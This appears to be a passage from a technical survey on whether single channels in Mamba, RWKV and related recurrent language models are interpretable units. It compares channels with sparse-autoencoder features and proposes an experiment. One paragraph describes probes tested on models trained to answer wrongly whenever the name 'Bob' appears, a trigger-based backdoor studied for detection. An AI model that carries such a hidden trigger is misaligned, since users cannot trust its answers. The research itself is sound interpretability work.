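This baseline tests whether a unit recurs in another model, not whether it is interpretable in its own. If a Mamba channel responded consistently to French text while Pythia spread the same information over 50 neurons, the channel would be easy to label but might have no good match among Pythia's neurons. Similarly, Brown and colleagues found that the neurons of image classifiers of a single design did not correspond from one training run to the next.

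The comparison also favoured the dictionaries in two ways. Mamba's autoencoders had 589,824 features, while the model has only 36,864 inner channels, so each Pythia feature had 16 times as many possible partners as each Pythia neuron. Training also pushes the autoencoders' features to be inactive on most tokens, while Mamba's own training puts no such pressure on its inner channels. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap between 0.74 and almost zero, but the baseline needed a control. Wang and colleagues could have randomly rotated Mamba's inner vector and matched the rotated channels too, to test whether the real channels do any better than arbitrary directions.

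### Near-total agreement with low overlap

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. It used one dictionary from the middle of each model, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, and recorded only whether each feature was active at each token.

The score for two features is their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is active. If one feature is active on tokens 1, 2 and 3 and the other on tokens 2, 3 and 4, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

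Nagaraj and colleagues count a Mamba feature as aligned if its best match in Pythia scores above 0.35. By this criterion, 12,285 of the 12,288 features (99.98 percent) are aligned, which they take as preliminary support for different architectures learning the same features. But all the best scores lie between 0.234 and 0.412, and the threshold comes from this same range. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.41 means that about 58 percent of the tokens that activate one also activate the other. At the threshold of 0.35, the overlap is 52 percent.

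Chance could also produce such scores if the features are active often enough. A Mamba feature that is active on 40 percent of tokens scores 0.40 with any Pythia feature that is always active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 58 percent of tokens score 0.41 on average. If each were active on only 1 percent of tokens, the chance score would be about 0.005, and a score of 0.4 would be strong evidence of a real match. Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features are active and acknowledge that they have no chance baseline. Shifting one model's feature activations by a few thousand tokens and repeating the matching would provide a baseline.

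The narrow range is also hard to reconcile with the many nearly perfect pairs that Wang and colleagues found in a similar pair of models. They searched every layer, which gave them more chances of a good match, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Nagaraj and colleagues examined the three Mamba features below the threshold. One responds to the "External links" headings near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another to the slashes in web addresses. The third responds to table timestamps, slashes, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capitalized foreign words, while its closest partner in Pythia responds only to line breaks after timestamps in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba needs the landmark features to reset its memory, and that its fixed-size memory forces unrelated kinds of formatting into one feature.

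The data don't test either suggestion. Testing for resets would require checking whether Δ rises on those tokens, as Jiang and Zhang did for BOS specialists. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba's smaller dictionary could have produced the mixed feature by itself. Their study also has no single-channel baseline, either residual or inner.

### Dictionary entries shaped like memory writes

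Layers in the newer designs store their memory as a table, which a dictionary of residual directions can't represent, so Young trained WriteSAE, an autoencoder for these tables. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, each head has a table of 128 rows and 128 columns, and each token writes the outer product of a key vector and a value vector to it. Each dictionary entry, which Young calls an atom, is also an outer product, of a pattern over the key channels and a pattern over the value channels. An atom therefore needs 256 numbers, while an unrestricted table needs 16,384.

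Young tests the atoms by replacing single writes:

1. Find a token at which the autoencoder activates some atoms, and take the one with the largest coefficient.
2. Remove the model's own write at that token from the memory.
3. Insert the atom instead, multiplied by its coefficient, and run the rest of the model.
4. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions.

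Young runs the same test with the write deleted, and again with a random atom in its place. At 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions in layers 1, 9 and 17 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the learned atom gave predictions closer to the original than deletion did.

Doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom and 1.09 with the write deleted, a reduction of roughly 63 percent. In layers 1 and 17 the reduction was only 27 and 29 percent. Young also reports divergences below 0.001 for typical atoms when summarizing each atom separately, so the win rates are easier to interpret than the absolute sizes of the divergences.

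The test gave very different results in other models. The table also shows the median cosine similarity between the atoms and the model's own writes, for the atoms that Young classed as aligned with those writes. For random patterns, the similarity is about 0.001.

| Model | Cosine similarity to the model's writes | Positions where the atom beat deletion |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3 percent |
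| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.262 | 92.4 percent |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3 percent |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.152 | 48 percent |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 0.058 | 88.1 percent |

An atom that did only as well as deletion would win half the time, so the method worked in two of these five models. For RWKV-7, Young used a slightly different version of the test, rescaling the atom to the size of the model's write.

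Atoms that resembled the model's writes weren't better replacements. DeltaNet had the best-aligned atoms (only six of them) and failed the test, while Mamba-2 had the worst-aligned ones and passed. Young attributes DeltaNet's failure to its lack of decay. Without decay, the table at any token accumulates all earlier writes, so a dictionary trained on tables learns their average direction instead of the latest write. Within Qwen3.5-0.8B, the aligned atoms won 91.4 percent of the time and the others 89.0 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

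Young attributes the weak alignment in Mamba-2 to the shape of its writes, describing them as diagonal updates. In Dao and Gu's equations, however, a Mamba-2 head writes an outer product, B_t x_tᵀ, just as Gated DeltaNet does, and applies one decay to the whole table. Something else must therefore cause the difference in alignment, perhaps the delta rule, the training of the model or the dictionary.

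Steering through the memory also worked in only one of the two designs. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young chose a direction in the table that should favour a particular word and wrote it at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write. For words the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, this raised the share of continuations containing the word from 33 to 100 percent. The same method had no effect in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2.

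### Do the atoms reduce to channels?

An atom would amount to a single channel if nearly all the weight in its value pattern fell on one value channel. The replacement test doesn't include such an atom, so it can't show whether a single channel would have done as well. The memory update gives no reason to expect such an atom, since it has no preferred axes within a head in either Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2. But training can still favour some axes, as Nazari and colleagues saw in the value channels of Nemotron-H.

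Young's setup would make the comparison easy. At each position, one could keep only the largest value channel of the model's own write, then the largest two, four and so on, and count how many channels are needed to match the learned atom. Repeating this after a random rotation of the value channels would show whether the original channels have any advantage over the rotated ones.

Channels do have one practical advantage over atoms, which is that they are the same for everyone who studies a given model. When Young retrained the dictionary from different random starts, fewer than 1 percent of the atoms reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although the numbers of aligned and unaligned atoms varied by only 4 to 12 percent. A colleague who retrained the dictionary might therefore not find the original atom that responds to pieces of newly introduced names. Value channel 7 would still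 be there, although it probably has no counterpart in another training run of the model.

Wang and colleagues found much better agreement between dictionaries, with an average correlation of 0.81 for two sets trained on the same model. They measured whether two features respond on the same tokens, which is an easier test to pass than whether they point in nearly the same direction. Young's dictionary also had few atoms to match, since only 316 of its 2,048 were active on held-out text.

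### Steering vectors, lenses and probes

Researchers can find useful directions without training a dictionary. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three such tools, designed for transformers, to Mamba and RWKV.

The steering vector was the average residual vector for answers that show a behaviour minus the average for answers that show the opposite. Adding it to the residual stream while the model ran changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B, compared with 0.20 in a transformer trained on the same data. It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model.

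The tuned lens uses a learned linear map at each layer to turn the residual vector into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV-4, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth.

Paulo and colleagues used linear classifiers, called probes, to study models that had learned to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained the probes on easy questions with the name "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The probes still separated correct from incorrect answers, scoring above 70 percent, where guessing gives 50.

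These tools all use weighted sums of residual channels, so in Mamba they would work about as well if the residual stream were rotated and the weights that read from and write to it were adjusted to match. Their success is therefore not evidence for or against single channels being meaningful.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the memory of an RWKV-5 model with seven billion parameters. They subtracted its memory after "Write in English" from its memory after "Use French", and added half of the difference just before the reply. Asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. This shows that the memory influences the language of the reply, but because the added vector can change every cell of the memory, it doesn't show which channels hold that information. RWKV-5's decays belong to key channels, so a follow-up could add the vector only in the rows with the longest half-lives.

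They left out StripedHyena because it contains attention layers. The dictionary studies by Wang, Nagaraj, Young and their colleagues don't include Hyena either.

### Comparing residual axes with random rotations

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested coordinate axes directly. Their 12 language models include Mamba with 130, 370 and 790 million parameters, alongside transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama.

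De Varda and colleagues start with a target, such as human ratings of how pleasant words are. They find the single residual channel that correlates best with the ratings on one part of the data, then measure its correlation on held-out data. They repeat the search after randomly rotating the residual vectors. If the original axes were arbitrary, they would do no better than the rotated ones. Finally, they use gradient descent to learn the rotation whose axes match the target best.

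The targets were the channels of other language models, the brain activity of people reading sentences, and linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness. The original axes did slightly better than random axes for all three.

| Target | Average correlation, original axes | Average correlation, randomly rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Channels of other models, with Pythia-160M as the reference | 0.27 | 0.25 |
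| Brain activity, first set of sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain activity, second set of sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

For the linguistic properties, the average advantage of the original axes ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for sensory ratings of words. The advantage was small, but it appeared in every model for the brain data and for grammar, and in at least 9 of the 12 models for the other properties.

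The learned rotations did far better, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.78 on the linguistic properties. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each, so the advantage didn't come from tailoring the axes to each task. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes partially canonical.

Like a dictionary, a learned rotation is a set of directions, although it has only as many directions as there are channels and keeps them at right angles. Of these studies, this one therefore comes closest to comparing channels with learned directions in a recurrent model. But de Varda and colleagues fitted the rotation to the targets, while autoencoders are trained without them, so autoencoder features could do worse than the learned rotation.

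The result is more consistent with *Polymorphism Is Rotation* than it first appears. That paper found that the residual axes of separately trained models differ by an essentially random rotation, but a nearly random rotation can still leave a faint correspondence between axes. When De Varda and colleagues compared two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random initializations, the advantage of the original axes was about as small as for other pairs of models.

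Most of that correspondence comes from training. Across five sizes of Pythia, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003 before training, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after training. De Varda and colleagues mention Adam as a possible cause, citing *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*.

The pattern was very similar in Mamba and the transformers, as we would expect, since Mamba's scan doesn't single out residual axes. Repeating the test on RWKV-4 would be more revealing because of its token shift.

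De Varda and colleagues point out that an axis can outperform random directions without having a single meaning. When they predicted the linguistic properties from all the residual channels together, the weights in every model were concentrated on fewer channels than after a random rotation. So a handful of channels can be informative even when no single one is enough.

Inner channels might do better than residual ones. After the SiLU, they resemble the neurons in a transformer's feedforward block, which have also just passed through an elementwise nonlinearity. De Varda and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues in which explanations built from such neurons needed about as few units as explanations built from autoencoder features. That work was on transformers, whose neurons have no memory of their own.

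### An experiment on inner channels

Wang et al., Nagaraj et al. and de Varda et al. did not score a recurrent model's inner channels against dictionary features from the same model, and Young's replacement test has no single-channel condition. Such a comparison needs a layer with a known function, and Wang et al. identified one in Mamba-130M.

Wang and colleagues studied induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. They replaced one layer's memory at a time with the memory from a prompt that had a different token in place of B. Replacing layer 17's memory lowered the model's score for B by 8 to 10 logits (the numbers the model turns into probabilities), while replacing any other layer's memory lowered it by no more than about 2. The effect was nearly as large when the two A's were 128 tokens apart as when they were 8 apart. Layer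 17 stores the pair at the token after B, where the short convolution has brought A and B together. The study didn't divide the layer into channels.

The experiment would record the inner vector that enters the layer 17 scan, using a large sample of text. It would rescale each channel to the same variance so that outlier channels do not dominate the rotations, and then compare four sets of units.

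| Units | What they would test |
|---|---|
| The 1,536 inner channels | How useful single channels are |
| The same vector after a random rotation | Whether any set of perpendicular directions would do as well |
| The same vector after rotations that mix only channels with similar memory lengths | Whether the memory length matters but the individual channel does not |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder trained on this inner vector | How useful learned directions are |

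One test would measure how well people or models can describe the units. A language model would read the passages where a unit is most active and write a description, and a second model would use only that description to predict where the unit is active in new text. Neither model would know which set the unit came from. Autoencoder features are zero on most tokens and inner channels rarely are, so the test should use the same fraction of tokens for every unit, such as the 1 percent with the highest activation.

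The other measure would be causal. At the token after B, the researcher would keep the k units that matter most for the prediction, set the rest to their averages, and measure how much of the model's preference for B remains. The researcher would choose the units using one set of prompts and compute the scores on another. The step sizes, B_t and C_t should be computed from the unedited vector, because in Mamba-1 changing one inner channel can alter the memory of all the others.

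The features have an advantage here because there are more of them to choose from. Picking one unit out of 1,536 takes 10.6 bits of information, and picking one out of 24,576, the size of Wang and colleagues' dictionaries, takes 14.6. Specifying 20 features therefore takes about as much information as specifying 28 channels, and the comparison should allow for that.

If the original channels did no better than rotated ones, a label on a single channel would be no more informative than a label on an arbitrary direction. If they matched the autoencoder features under equal conditions, channels would be adequate units, at least for this task. Their performance could also fall between that of rotated channels and autoencoder features, as the residual axes did in de Varda and colleagues' study. If the original channels beat full rotations but only tied with rotations among channels of similar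 memory length, the meaningful unit would be a group of such channels.

The dictionary would also show directly how far its features spread over the inner channels. For a feature with weights w_c, the effective number of channels is

(Σ_c w_c²)² / Σ_c w_c⁴.

This equals 1 if all the weight is on one channel and 100 if it is spread evenly over 100. For a random direction in 1,536 dimensions it is about 512. Features with values of 5 or 10 would be close to single channels, while values near 500 would mean the channels are no better aligned with the features than arbitrary axes.

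Residual dictionaries like those of Wang and colleagues allow a check that takes less compute. Each inner channel writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction, given by its column of the output projection. One could compare the dictionary's directions with these columns, and then with the columns after a random rotation of the inner channels, to see whether some residual features come mostly from single inner channels.

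A positive result in Mamba-1 wouldn't show that the separate memories are responsible, because the SiLU and the gate also act on each channel separately. The same test on Mamba-2 would help distinguish these causes, since its scan has no preferred axes within a head. If the original channels still beat rotations within a head, the elementwise steps or the training must be enough to make single channels stand out.
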